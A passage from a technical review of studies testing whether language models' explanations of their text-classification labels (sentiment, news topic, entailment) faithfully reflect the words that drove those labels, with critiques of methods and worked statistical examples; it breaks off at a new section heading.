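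With the same spread of 0.24, 2,170 errors on WikiOntology would give an interval of about ±0.01. The reported one is nearly seven times as wide. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of errors, a sevenfold difference in width means almost a fiftyfold difference in number:

(1.96 × 0.24 / 0.0685)² ≈ 47.

A larger spread on WikiOntology can't account for the gap. Average support coverage for wrong labels is 0.302, so the spread could be at most 0.46, and only if every explanation mentioned either all of the cues or none of them. Even then, the reported interval would correspond to about 170 errors.

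Judging by the width of the intervals, the WikiOntology figures probably rest on a few dozen wrong labels, though an unusual bootstrap procedure could also have produced those intervals. But the five-cue differences and intervals are identical to the third decimal place in the two versions, which would make sense if they came from an early run on a smaller sample. An asymmetry of 0.304 from about 50 errors is still clearly distinguishable from zero, but it is much weaker evidence than a study of 70,000 entries seems to offer. This is particularly so because DeepSeek-R1's topic errors cluster in a few confusions, such as mistaking companies for buildings, and 50 errors may include only a handful of each.

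## Why do explanations of wrong labels cite more contradicting words?

The most natural account of the asymmetry is that misleading words lead the model to a wrong label and then appear in its explanation. Patil leans towards this account, writing that explanations of wrong labels "more often highlight misleading cues present in the input". If this account is right, readers can learn something about how an error arose from the model's explanation of it. But several other processes would produce similar figures, including one in which the cited words have no influence on the label. These processes are hard to tell apart, partly because Patil is unclear about how the cues were scored.

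### Which label the cues are measured against

Patil sometimes describes the reference label as the model's predicted label and sometimes as the true label. The detailed account of the calculation uses a third option, the class predicted by the *classifier* (the logistic regression or SVM). The choice makes no difference on most texts, where the model, the classifier and the dataset agree, but it can reverse the result on the model's errors.

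The true label of the invented review ("The plot is dull, but the acting is superb and the ending moving") is Positive, and the linear classifier also classifies it as Positive, with a score of 0.4. Suppose the language model answers Negative and gives "dull plot" as its reason.

| Reference label | Supporting cues cited | Contradicting cues cited |
|---|---|---|
| True label (Positive) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
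| Classifier's class (Positive) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Model's own label (Negative) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The explanation is the same in every row. It cites only words that favour the label the model gave, as most people would expect. The reference label determines whether the explanation looks excellent or terrible.

One-sided explanations of this kind are enough to create an asymmetry. A model could choose Positive or Negative at random and then quote the words that best fit its choice. Its explanations would be completely unfaithful, because no word influenced the label. Yet they would cite words that support the true label when the choice was right and words that contradict it when the choice was wrong. Patil takes the asymmetry as a sign that explanations follow the predictive evidence in the text "rather than functioning purely as a post-hoc narrative", but this model's explanations would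 be purely post-hoc and still show the full asymmetry.

IMDB has only two labels, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the reported result could come about this way. Assume that DeepSeek-R1's explanations are equally one-sided whether the label is right or wrong. They mention a share *s* of the strongest cues for the model's own label and a smaller share *c* of the strongest cues against it. If the reference label is the classifier's class, then wherever the classifier disagrees with the model the two kinds of cue swap places, and the explanation scores *c* for support and *s* for contradiction. Let *p* be the fraction of the model's correct labels on which the classifier disagrees, and *q* the same fraction for its wrong labels. Average support coverage minus average contradiction coverage is then (1 − 2p)(s − c) for correct labels and (1 − 2q)(s − c) for wrong ones, so

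asymmetry = 2 × (q − p) × (s − c).

The accuracy of the classifier ties *p* and *q* together, and the accuracy of a similar classifier is enough for a rough answer without Patil's own figure. *A Comparative Study on TF-IDF feature Weighting Method and its Analysis* (2023) reports that a logistic regression on short word sequences labelled 90.47% of IMDB reviews correctly. At that rate it would mislabel about 2,380 of the 25,000 test reviews, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 875. With the exact-match coverage from the first version of Patil's study, the equations give p ≈ 0.08, s − c ≈ 0.23 and q ≈ 0.44. So if the classifier is right on 44% of the reviews that DeepSeek-R1 gets wrong, equally one-sided explanations account for the entire IMDB asymmetry. With lemma matching, 36% is enough. That is plausible on these harder reviews for a classifier that labels about 90% of all reviews correctly.

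With exact matching, explanations of wrong labels mention somewhat fewer of the listed words altogether, which one-sidedness can't explain. Swapping the cues moves hits from support to contradiction without changing their total, so the sum of the two coverages should be the same for right and wrong labels. It is nearly the same with lemma matching (0.38 and 0.37), but with exact matching it falls from 0.54 to 0.47.

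The classifier's lower accuracy on IMDB also means that it is wrong on at least about 1,500 reviews that DeepSeek-R1 labels correctly. Because cues are scored against the classifier's class, a good explanation of one of those correct labels is counted as citing contradicting words. This shrinks the measured gap between wrong and correct labels and makes the average for correct labels harder to interpret.

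On AG News, the same reasoning predicts more contradicting cues than the explanations cite. A linear classifier as good as the published ones would be right on at least half of DeepSeek-R1's errors. If the classifier's class is the reference label, one-sided explanations of wrong labels should then cite at least as many contradicting cues as supporting ones, but they cite nearly twice as many supporting cues. With four labels, a word that supports one label need not contradict another. For example, "software" might raise the scores of both Business and Sci/Tech and so count as support for either. The explanations may also mention evidence for more than one topic, or Patil may have measured coverage against the model's own label.

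If so, the asymmetry would be more interesting, because attaching a one-sided explanation to a wrong label would no longer be enough to produce it. It still wouldn't be decisive. Suppose a news item is mostly about company earnings and the model labels it Sci/Tech. The text may contain only one or two strong cues for Sci/Tech, so weak ones such as "new" will fill the rest of the top five. If there are two strong cues and the explanation cites only those, it covers two of the five. The same kind of explanation for a real technology story would probably cover more, because more of the top five would be worth citing.

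Calculating the asymmetry separately for each of the three reference labels would settle this. Patil has the texts, the explanations and the word weights, so the calculation needs no new answers from DeepSeek-R1. The most useful texts would be those that the model gets wrong and the classifier gets right, since the choice of reference label matters most there.

### What happens when the words are removed

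Patil also ran one experiment on the model's behaviour, removing the strongest supporting cues, the strongest contradicting cues or a random set of words from each AG News item and having the model label the item again.

| Words removed | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.8537 | – | – |
| Supporting cues | 0.8475 | 230 | 276 |
| Contradicting cues | 0.8768 | 270 | 98 |

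The counts in the last two columns are relative to random removal. Removing contradicting cues corrects 270 errors and introduces 98, a net gain of 172 out of 7,458 items. This 2.3% gain matches the gap between 0.8768 and 0.8537.

That gain is far too large to be due to chance. If removing contradicting cues were no better than removing random words, each item whose label changed from right to wrong or back would be equally likely to go either way. The excess of changes in one direction over the other would then typically be about the square root of the number of such items, √368 ≈ 19, but the observed excess is 172. For supporting cues the excess is 46, only about twice the √506 ≈ 22 typical of chance, and accuracy falls by 0.6 points. These figures solidly support Patil's conclusion that contradicting cues introduce conflicting evidence for the model, but they are weak evidence that the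 strongest supporting cues matter.

When Patil removed the contradicting cues, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.7%, about 220 more correct labels. This suggests that the removed words counted against the classifier's class, which is usually the true label, rather than the model's own label. Removing words that count against the model's own label should make it surer of that label, whether the label is right or wrong. If the model had wrongly called the invented review Negative, for example, Patil would have deleted "superb" and "moving", which should make it surer of Negative. Hardly any label should then change, and accuracy should stay near 84.7%.

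They would also make sense if Patil had used the true label, and the published counts can't fully rule this out. But the 98 introduced errors are slightly easier to explain if the reference was the classifier's class. Where the classifier is wrong and the model is right, deleting the words that oppose the classifier's class removes evidence for the correct answer. If the true label were the reference, every new error would have to come from damaged text or variation between runs.

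On either reading, the improvement partly reflects information from outside the language model. A linear classifier trained on the dataset's labels determines which words count as contradicting, and deleting them pushes the text towards that classifier's answer. If the classifier is right more often than the language model, as published results for this dataset suggest, accuracy will rise. The removed words need not seem misleading to a reader, since they might be good evidence for Sci/Tech in an item labelled Business.

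Even removing *supporting* cues corrected 230 errors, not many fewer than the 270 corrected by removing contradicting cues. The difference in new errors was much larger, with 276 after removing supporting cues and 98 after removing contradicting ones. Some of the 230 may be cases where the classifier and the model shared a wrong label, so removing support for it helped. Others may be borderline items whose label changes after almost any edit. Comparing a second random removal with the first would show how many labels change for no particular reason, but Patil reports no such comparison.

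The comparison also lacks the model's accuracy on intact text under the same conditions. The only available figure is the 84.7% from the main study, which is practically identical to the accuracy after the strongest supporting words were removed. Taken at face value, removing those words did no net harm, and removing random words improved accuracy by about 0.7 points, or some 50 items. There is no obvious reason why random deletion would help, so a difference in the prompt or the run is a more likely cause. In that case, the intact figure isn't a reliable baseline, and only the three kinds of removal can safely be compared with one another. This problem doesn't affect the 2.3-point gain over random removal.

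Most labels did not depend on the supporting cues. Removing them led to a different label than removing random words in only about 7.3% of cases, or some 545 items. News items usually contain several signs of their topic, so a model can reach the same label without the five most predictive words if a team's name or a match score remains. A high score for support coverage therefore often means that the explanation cites words the model didn't need, at least when only a small group of them is removed at a time.

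### Texts with evidence on both sides

Explanations of wrong labels could cite more contradicting words because difficult texts contain more of them, even if the explanations had no connection with the labels. Texts with strong evidence for more than one label are harder to classify. They also contain more striking words that count as contradicting the label, so any summary of them is likely to mention some.

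Explanations of wrong labels could cite more contradicting words even if a model always listed every strongly worded opinion in the review, whichever label it chose. Suppose such a model labels ten reviews of pure praise, all correctly, and ten mixed reviews, half of them correctly. Coverage is 1 for support and 0 for contradiction in the praise, and 1 for both in the mixed reviews. Contradiction coverage then averages 5/15, or 0.33, for the fifteen correct labels and 1 for the five wrong ones. The asymmetry is 0.67, even though the explanations of right and wrong labels are exactly alike within the mixed group.

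IMDB does contain reviews like this. Northcutt and colleagues had five people judge each flagged review and let them answer that both labels fitted or that neither did. For 552 reviews, no answer won a majority. Five people choosing between only two labels always produce a majority, so at least one person must have answered "both" or "neither" for each of these reviews. If DeepSeek-R1 did no better than chance on them, they would account for about 276 of its roughly 875 errors, nearly a third. We don't know how it did on them, and some may be vague rather than mixed. Still, reviews that careful readers disagree about could make up a substantial share of the "wrong" group.

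Mixed evidence can't be the whole explanation in this simple form, because the imaginary model cites all the supporting cues every time, whereas DeepSeek-R1 cites fewer of them when it is wrong: slightly fewer on AG News and far fewer on WikiOntology. A limit on length might explain the drop, since an explanation of two or three sentences that uses one of them for contradicting evidence has less room for supporting cues.

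Comparing texts with a similar balance of evidence would separate the two effects. A text's balance can be defined as its supporting contributions divided by the total size of all contributions. In the invented review, the supporting contributions add up to 1.4 and the contradicting ones to 1.0, so the balance is 1.4/2.4, or about 0.58. Patil could compare explanations of right and wrong labels only among texts with a balance between, say, 0.55 and 0.60. If the asymmetry disappeared within such bands, the difficulty of the texts would explain it; otherwise, there would be some other reason. The published averages combine easy and hard texts, and matching them by balance would probably be the most informative control after fixing the reference label.

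### Explanations that repeat the name of the label

An explanation usually names the label it explains, and on topic tasks that name can itself be a cue. For example, WikiOntology's classes include Album and Film. In an invented entry whose reference label is Album, "*Night Train* is the soundtrack album to the film of the same name", the word "album" is a supporting cue and "film" is very likely a contradicting one. A model that chooses Album and explains that the entry describes an album scores a supporting hit, while a model that chooses Film and explains that it describes a film scores a contradicting hit, even though both explanations only restate the label without giving a reason for it.

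With five cues, each one that an explanation mentions adds 0.2 to coverage. The reported difference in support coverage on WikiOntology is 0.213, slightly more than one cue. Class names could in principle account for nearly all of this difference if they were among the top five cues for almost every entry and explanations mentioned them only when the label was right.

The results for different numbers of cues suggest that names play a smaller part. Multiplying the asymmetry by the number of cues converts it to a number of words.

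| Cues of each kind (WikiOntology, lemma matching) | Asymmetry | Asymmetry in words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.345 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.304 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.291 | 2.0 |

A class name is a strong enough cue that it would normally be in the top three already, so its effect, counted in words, should stay the same as the list gets longer. But the observed asymmetry doubles, so cues further down the list evidently contribute as well.

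Some of those further cues may repeat the class name. Patil's classifiers use two-word phrases as well as single words, so an explanation that mentions a "studio album" can count as citing three cues ("studio", "album" and "studio album"). Measured in words, the asymmetry also grows on IMDB, from about 0.5 at three cues to 0.8 at seven, and label names matter less there because reviewers seldom call a film "positive". Class names therefore probably add to the asymmetry on WikiOntology without creating it, and they may be one reason it is largest on that dataset.

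As a simple control, Patil could delete class names, their inflected forms and any phrase that contains them from the cue lists, fill the gaps with the next strongest cues, and recalculate coverage.

### Words that misled the model and words it only mentioned

Contradicting words may still mislead the model, and its explanations may report them. The removal experiment shows that such words affect some labels. It can't show that the explanations identified the right ones, because Patil used the classifier's ranking to choose which words to delete, whether or not an explanation had cited them. On AG News, explanations of wrong labels mention only about a quarter of the five strongest contradicting words, so they probably left out most of the deleted words. Any of the 270 corrections may have come from deleting words the explanations omitted.

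A sharper test would use only wrong labels. For each one, an experimenter would delete the contradicting cues cited in the explanation and, in a separate run, the same number of uncited contradicting cues with similar weights. If deleting the cited cues restored the correct label more often, the explanations would contain information about what misled the model. If both deletions worked equally well, the citations would add nothing to what the linear classifier already shows. Unlike the other controls, this test requires running the language model again.

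Coverage also counts contradicting words that an explanation mentions only to concede a point. If the model makes more of these concessions when it is unsure, they could explain the asymmetry, but only when the reference label is the model's own. Suppose the model labels the invented review Negative and writes, "The acting is superb and the ending moving, but the dull plot spoils the film." The concession adds two contradicting hits if the reference label is Negative, but two supporting hits if it is Positive. In the second case, the model's label is wrong and its explanation covers all the supporting and contradicting words. So when the reference is the classifier's class or the true label, concessions in explanations of wrong labels usually make the asymmetry smaller. They might also be why explanations of wrong labels on AG News still cite so many supporting cues. Testing this would require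 marking whether each cited word appears as a reason for the label or against it.

### Patil's stated limits and a missing baseline

Besides the gap between coverage and faithfulness and the trouble with paraphrase, the main other limit Patil acknowledges is that the analysis covers only three, five and seven cues, so it may miss evidence spread over many words. Patil suggests adding measures of similarity in meaning, methods that weigh words in context, and evidence marked by people.

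In the first version of the study, Patil adds that logistic regression misses meaning that depends on how words combine, such as negation. Patil's preprocessing removes stop words, very common words that carry little topic information, and standard lists of these include "not". "Not dull" then becomes "dull", a cue against Positive, and an explanation that correctly quotes the phrase as praise is counted as citing a contradicting word. Patil also warned in that version against "overinterpreting lexical alignment as evidence of faithful reasoning". In the revision, Patil is more willing to read the asymmetry as evidence that the explanations are not purely post-hoc narrative.

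That stronger claim needs a baseline, which shuffling the explanations could provide. An experimenter would pair each text with an explanation that the model wrote for a *different* text with the same predicted label, then measure coverage as before. An explanation of another Negative review might read, "The reviewer finds the plot dull and the jokes stale." Paired with the invented review, it would count as covering both "dull" and "plot", although the model wrote it about another film. Any asymmetry that remains after shuffling comes from vocabulary associated with the label, including the label's name. Only coverage above this baseline would show that the genuine explanations refer to evidence in the particular text. Even a large difference would not rule out the coin-tossing model, whose explanations quote the right text for a label that the text did not determine.

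## When a model lists its most important words, do those words move its label?

Patil's coverage figures compare an explanation with a second classifier. An experimenter can test whether the cited words matter to the language model itself by asking it which words decided its label, deleting them, and having the same model label the remaining text. Researchers have done this with about ten models. The cited words usually matter more than words picked at random, though not on every task. Words that people marked as evidence often matter more than the words the model cited. Much of this evidence is hard to interpret because the label can stay the same even when the deleted words helped produce it.

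### Word scores for film reviews

In the earliest of these studies, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT score every word in their 100 film-review sentences, then compared its scores with those from occlusion and LIME. For each method, they measured comprehensiveness, which is the drop in confidence after deleting the highest-scoring words. They also counted how often deleting the top word flipped the label.

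| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness, scores first | Comprehensiveness, label first | Labels flipped by the top word, scores first | Labels flipped by the top word, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.20 | 18% | 14% |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.27 | 13% | 10% |
| ChatGPT itself | 0.19 | 0.27 | 16% | 7% |

On comprehensiveness, ChatGPT's own scores did at least as well as LIME's and took a tiny fraction of the computation. But the table has no row for random words, so we can't tell whether deleting those would also score about 0.19. ChatGPT did worse than LIME on short lists, which are closer to what people get in an ordinary chat. Deleting the few words that ChatGPT listed lowered its confidence by 0.10 or 0.11, depending on whether the label or the explanation came first, compared with 0.17 or 0.18 for the same number of words chosen by LIME. Asking for the scores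 also lowered ChatGPT's accuracy, so all the scores in the table explain a slightly worse classifier than the one people would normally use.

The three methods got similar results but differed greatly in which words they marked as important. Huang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The tests may not be sensitive enough to separate good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods may be mediocre and have missed a much better explanation.

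The first seems more likely, because so many words were tied. ChatGPT tended to give round numbers such as 0.5 and 0.75, and in the scores-first version it used fewer than three different values, on average, for a sentence of 18 words. Its confidence was just as coarse. Deleting a single word did not change it for 82.6% of words in the scores-first version and 54.5% in the label-first version, so occlusion gave all those words a score of zero. When words tied, the experimenters deleted them in random order. Two rankings based largely on random tie-breaks will disagree with each other and still perform about equally well.

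In one sequence of deletions, removing the most obviously positive word lowered ChatGPT's confidence number only slightly. ChatGPT gave 0.90 to "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". The number stayed at 0.90 without "ever" and fell only to 0.80 without "greatest", the word most readers would say makes the sentence praise. It was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" remained, then dropped to 0.50 when the experimenters deleted "One". ChatGPT could probably guess the missing word because "One of the … movies" is such a familiar frame for a compliment, which is also how Huang and colleagues explain the insensitivity.

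The number's scale may also be inconsistent. ChatGPT gave 0.00 to a review that opens "A hideous, confusing spectacle" and 0.70 to one complaining that a story "flattens instead of sharpens". Unless ChatGPT misclassified the second review as positive, the first score measured how positive the review was, and the second measured its confidence in a negative label.

### Negation and word-by-word scores

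ChatGPT also scored a sentence that begins "It's never a good sign when a film's star" and goes on to say that the star is in a coma for the whole film. These are its non-zero scores, in order:

| It | 's | never | good | sign | 's (in "film's") | star | spends | coma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

The word scores add up to +2.3, but ChatGPT then correctly labelled the sentence negative, with a confidence of 0.7. It wrote the scores first, so they were already in its context when it chose the label, and it plainly didn't choose by adding them up.

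"Good" is a positive word and "never a good sign" is a negative phrase, and a single number for "good" has to leave out one of those facts. A small invented example makes the difficulty exact. Suppose a model gives the phrase a score of −1 when both "never" and "good" are present, +1 with "good" alone, and 0 with "never" alone or with neither. Occlusion deletes one word at a time from the full phrase:

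good: −1 − 0 = −1

never: −1 − (+1) = −2

The two contributions add up to −3, although the words together changed the score by only −1. *SHAP*, a method related to LIME, avoids this mismatch by averaging a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added to the text. "Good" adds +1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so its average is 0. "Never" adds 0 when it comes first and −2 when it comes second, so its average is −1. These averages add up to the correct total, but "good" scores 0 even though the phrase would mean little without it. The word's contribution is therefore −1, 0 or, according to ChatGPT, +0.8, and each figure measures something slightly different.

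The coma sentence doesn't prove that ChatGPT ignored the words it scored. The scores-first prompt asked for the importance of each word, with −1 "implying a negative sentiment", and did not require the scores to add up to the label. ChatGPT may have rated how pleasant each word sounds, although that hardly explains +0.5 for "It". The label-first prompt asked how important each word had been to the classification, so its scores meant something different. In a review praising a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", "conflicted" scored −0.5 with the scores first and +0.8 with the label first, but ChatGPT labelled the review positive both times.

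Huang and colleagues tried to get finer scores by showing ChatGPT worked examples, but it copied them. After an example that scored "great" at 0.825, it gave "great" exactly 0.825 in the next review. Scores produced this way are imitations of someone else's explanation. A plain list of words that an experimenter can delete is more useful for finding out what moved the label.

### Why a label can survive the deletion of its reasons

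Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested such lists with a method that needs no confidence numbers. It has three steps, each in a fresh conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers. The model first labels a text. It then lists the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". The experimenters then replace each listed word with a marker for missing text, and the model labels the result, with "unknown" among the permitted answers. They count the explanation as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text.

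Madsen and colleagues ran this test on two sizes of Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), two sizes of Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral 7B. The texts were the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, two sets of questions about short stories, and 277 items from RTE, a task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a paragraph. The results varied widely by model and task. The larger Llama 2 named words that its answers depended on for RTE and the simpler of the two story sets, but not for IMDB. Mistral did far better on IMDB than any other model. Rewording the prompt made little difference for the larger Llama 2, the only model they tried it on. They conclude that people should not trust such explanations in general.

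One of the paper's examples suggests that an explanation may fail this test because the remaining text still supports the label. A reviewer calls a film about Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time", and complains that it seems set in America and that its Australian hero has an Irish accent. The larger Llama 2 labelled the review Negative and listed "awful" and "worst". With both words hidden, it answered Negative again, so the explanation failed. But most people would also have guessed Negative from the remaining text, which kept the complaints about the setting and the accent and still said that the story was important "but this movie is", followed by a hidden word.

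In a variant of the test, the model had to black out the important words itself. For the same review, Llama 2 blacked out "aKelly" (a typo in the original), "America" and "Irish", but left "awful" and "worst" in place. The label stayed Negative, so this explanation failed too. The test therefore gave the same result for a sensible explanation and one that is close to nonsense.

The label may therefore stay the same because the cited words don't matter, or because the rest of the text is enough without them. Deleting the cited words can't distinguish between these explanations, however many texts the experimenter uses. Also running the model on only the cited words helps a good deal.

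| | The cited words alone give the same label | The cited words alone do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Label changes without them** | They were needed, and they were enough | They were needed, but only along with other words |
| **Label stays without them** | They were enough, and so is the rest of the text | They probably did little |

"Awful" and "worst" would very likely land in the bottom left, and "aKelly", "America" and "Irish" in the bottom right. Madsen and colleagues did not run this second check. They prompted the model for words without which no one could tell the sentiment, which is a stricter standard. The first list fails that standard because it is incomplete. This is a fair criticism, but a much milder one than saying that the two words had nothing to do with the label.

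Redundancy also explains some of the variation between tasks. In one RTE item, the statement is that Microsoft's Hotmail has raised its storage to 250MB, and the paragraph gives the company, the service and the figure once each. With those hidden, Llama 2 answered "unknown" and noted that the paragraph did not mention Hotmail. A one-sentence news item has no other words that give the answer, whereas an angry film review has many. Redundancy also seems to explain why deleting the strongest supporting cues hardly lowered accuracy in Patil's experiment on AG News. But it can't fully explain the results, since Mistral passed on the same film reviews that Llama 2 failed. Mistral may have identified the words behind its decisions more accurately, or it may have listed more words or answered "unknown" more readily. The test doesn't limit the length of a list, so a model could pass every time by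 hiding the entire review.

The opposite test, in which the model edits the text to reverse its label, is easy to pass for a similar reason. Llama 2 and Mistral reversed the label consistently only on IMDB. The larger Llama 2 was asked to make as few edits as possible, but it rewrote almost the whole Ned Kelly review as an advertisement for the film. This shows that it can write a favourable review, but gives almost no evidence about which words had made the original Negative.

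*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) raises a more general objection that such tests measure consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine its inner workings. This description seems right, but an inconsistent result is still informative. If a model says that it can't judge a text without certain words and then judges it without them, its statement was false, regardless of what happened inside the model.

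### Models that give one label to everything

A model that answers Negative to every text would fall in the bottom left of the table above, so an experimenter needs a third run with the whole text hidden. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) included this run, and it undermined much of the paper's first set of results.

The experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks for which people had marked the evidence in each text. In e-SNLI the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER it decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim, and in MedicalBios it assigns a short biography to one of five medical occupations. On e-SNLI, hiding every word changed none of the labels from Mistral and Llama 2. Their accuracy was 31% and 38%, about what guessing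 among three labels would give. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both answered "entailment" (the second sentence follows) for more than 80% of the pairs. If hiding the listed words changes only 1% of a model's labels, that isn't evidence against the list when hiding every word changes none of them.

Some figures don't fit this account neatly. On FEVER, hiding everything changed 1.3% of Llama 3's labels, but hiding random words changed 12.7%. The model may label a partly hidden passage differently from a blank one, in which case some of those labels changed because the text had gaps in it.

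Fayyaz and colleagues then trained the models further on labelled examples of each task, which raised accuracy on e-SNLI and FEVER and made the labels depend on the text. On the biographies, where the models were already right 83% to 90% of the time, the same training instead lowered flip rates. Before training, hiding the human-marked words changed 44% of Mistral's labels, 50% of Llama 2's and 41% of Llama 3's. After training, it changed 14%, 20% and 22%.

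The marked words had stayed the same. Fayyaz and colleagues think that the models had learned more of the cues in the biographies and could use whatever remained visible. Hiding the whole biography still changed more than 70% of each model's labels, which supports this explanation. A flip rate thus depends on how many other cues the model can use as well as on how good the explanation is, so a better classifier can make the same explanation look worse. Comparisons between old and new models need care for this reason, because newer models can probably do more with the little text that remains.

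### Listed words against random ones

Comparisons are safer within a single model and task. The figures below show the share of labels that changed when Fayyaz and colleagues hid different sets of words after the extra training. For each text, they hid as many words as people had marked.

| Task and model | Words the model listed | Random words | Input × gradient | Human-marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
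| e-SNLI, Mistral | 16.3% | 27.0% | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| e-SNLI, Llama 2 | 33.0% | 26.7% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 22.3% | 28.3% | 46.0% | 51.0% |
| FEVER, Mistral | 7.3% | 5.0% | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| FEVER, Llama 2 | 8.3% | 7.0% | 11.3% | 14.3% |
| FEVER, Llama 3 | 11.3% | 8.7% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| MedicalBios, Mistral | 8.8% | 2.7% | 16.8% | 14.2% |
| MedicalBios, Llama 2 | 14.2% | 5.3% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
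| MedicalBios, Llama 3 | 16.1% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 22.3% |

*Input × gradient* is an attribution method, meaning it calculates each word's importance from the model's internals. It measures how much the label's score changes when a word's numerical representation changes slightly, then multiplies this by the representation.

The words that the models listed changed more labels than random words did in seven of the nine rows. On FEVER, the margin is only four to eight labels out of 300, which is too small to mean much. The margin is convincing on the biographies, where Llama 3's listed words changed 18 labels and random words changed one. On e-SNLI, the listed words changed fewer labels than random words did for two of the three models. Mistral's listed words changed about 49 labels out of 300 and random words changed about 81. That gap is 32 labels, and chance would typically produce a gap of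 11 or less.

A model's list may do worse than random words because it sometimes names the least important words. In one e-SNLI pair, "Five children playing soccer" is set against a sentence about ten children playing. People marked "five" and "ten", but Llama 3 named "children" and "playing", which appear in both sentences. The models also sometimes returned too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so the experimenters hid fewer words than with random selection, which always supplied the full number. This may explain part of the shortfall, but the published flip rates don't show how much.

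Input × gradient did better than the models' own lists in every row, and Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are the more faithful kind of explanation. This holds less well for models without the extra training, which is how people normally use them. Before that training, Llama 3's own words changed 37% of its labels on the biographies, compared with 29% for input × gradient. More surprisingly, the human-marked words did better than the model's own list in all nine rows, so people who had never seen the model picked out words that affected its labels more than the ones it listed.

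Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026) tested the newest models in these removal tests in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*. They had Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025, label 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive, and list the words behind each label. When they deleted those words, the F1 score for the labels fell from 0.82 to 0.61 for Llama 3 and from 0.87 to 0.65 for Gemma 3. Asking for phrases as well as single words changed these results by only 0.01.

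Carvalho and colleagues judge the language models to be unreliable explainers because SHAP and LIME produced larger drops, but this doesn't follow from their figures. They applied SHAP and LIME only to two conventional classifiers built from many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost, so the comparison changes the classifier as well as the explainer. The number of deleted words also differed widely. By their counts, SHAP removed about 12 words per comment from the random forest's input, when the average comment has 12 to 15, while Llama 3 listed only about 2.5. Llama 3's 21-point drop from deleting two or three words is arguably more impressive than a larger drop from deleting 12.

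Deleting about 4.2 words per comment lowered XGBoost's F1 from 0.79 to 0.42 when SHAP chose the words, and to 0.61 when they were chosen at random. No one ran random deletion on Llama 3 or Gemma 3, so it is unclear how much of their drop in F1 came from the choice of words. The comments are so short that deleting any words can lower F1, and when a deletion left a comment empty, the experimenters recorded it as not offensive without querying a model again.

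### Lists that people agree with

The models' own lists did better in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024). Brandl and Eberle tested Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B on film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and on 989 news articles that might contain signs of forced labour. They compared each list with the evidence humans had marked and with the results of layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces the label's score back through the network to the input words.

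Their measure of agreement, *Cohen's kappa*, corrects for the overlap that two people would reach by marking words at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the invented review from earlier ("The plot is dull, but the acting is superb and the ending moving"), the annotator marked five of the thirteen words and the model listed two of them. They agree on ten words (the two both chose and the eight neither chose), so observed agreement is 10/13, or 0.77. Chance agreement is (5/13 × 2/13) + (8/13 × 11/13) = 0.58, and kappa is 0.45.

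On the English reviews, kappa between the models' lists and the human marks was 0.53 to 0.60 for three of the models and about a third for Mixtral. Agreement between the attribution method and people was near zero on most of the data. On the forced-labour articles, agreement between models and people ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the sign of forced labour. To get usable lists for the reviews, Brandl and Eberle had to limit how many words the models listed. In early trials the models returned 80% of the words in a sentence, where people had marked about 30%, and a list that long would pass almost any removal test.

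Hiding the chosen words lowered the label's probability by about the same amount whether the models, people or the attribution method had chosen them, though the ranking of the three changed from task to task. Brandl and Eberle see this as support for the models' own explanations, which match the attribution method on faithfulness and are much closer to what people would say. But the test put the attribution method at a disadvantage, because it hid only words in the article, while the parts of the input the method rated most relevant were often in the *instruction*, such as the question or the definition of forced labour. All the lists in this section are limited in a similar way, because a model that lists words from the text can't name the part of the prompt that may have influenced its label most.

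They also asked for an explanation only when the model had labelled the text correctly. This hardly matters for the English reviews, where three of the four models were right at least 98% of the time, but on one of the forced-labour questions Mixtral was right only 39% of the time. Madsen and colleagues also discarded every wrong label, because a request to reverse a wrong label may need no edit. Fayyaz and colleagues kept the wrong labels, but they give one flip rate for right and wrong labels together.

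Leaving out examples the model mislabels makes agreement with people look like better evidence of faithfulness than it is. When the label is correct, the words a person would mark are often the ones that moved the model, so a model that only imitates human explanations will do well on both agreement and faithfulness. When the label is wrong, the words people mark support a different label, and even a perfectly faithful list may include none of them.

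## Does a free-text explanation mention the word that changed the label?

A removal test requires a list of words to delete, but people rarely ask a model for one and usually read a sentence or two of free text instead. An experimenter can still test such an explanation by adding a word to the input. If the label changes, a faithful explanation of the new label should mention the added word. Models often leave such words out, though they tend to mention them more often than added words that had no effect. Larger models do so more reliably, but on some tasks the difference is tiny.

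### Adding a word and reading the new explanation

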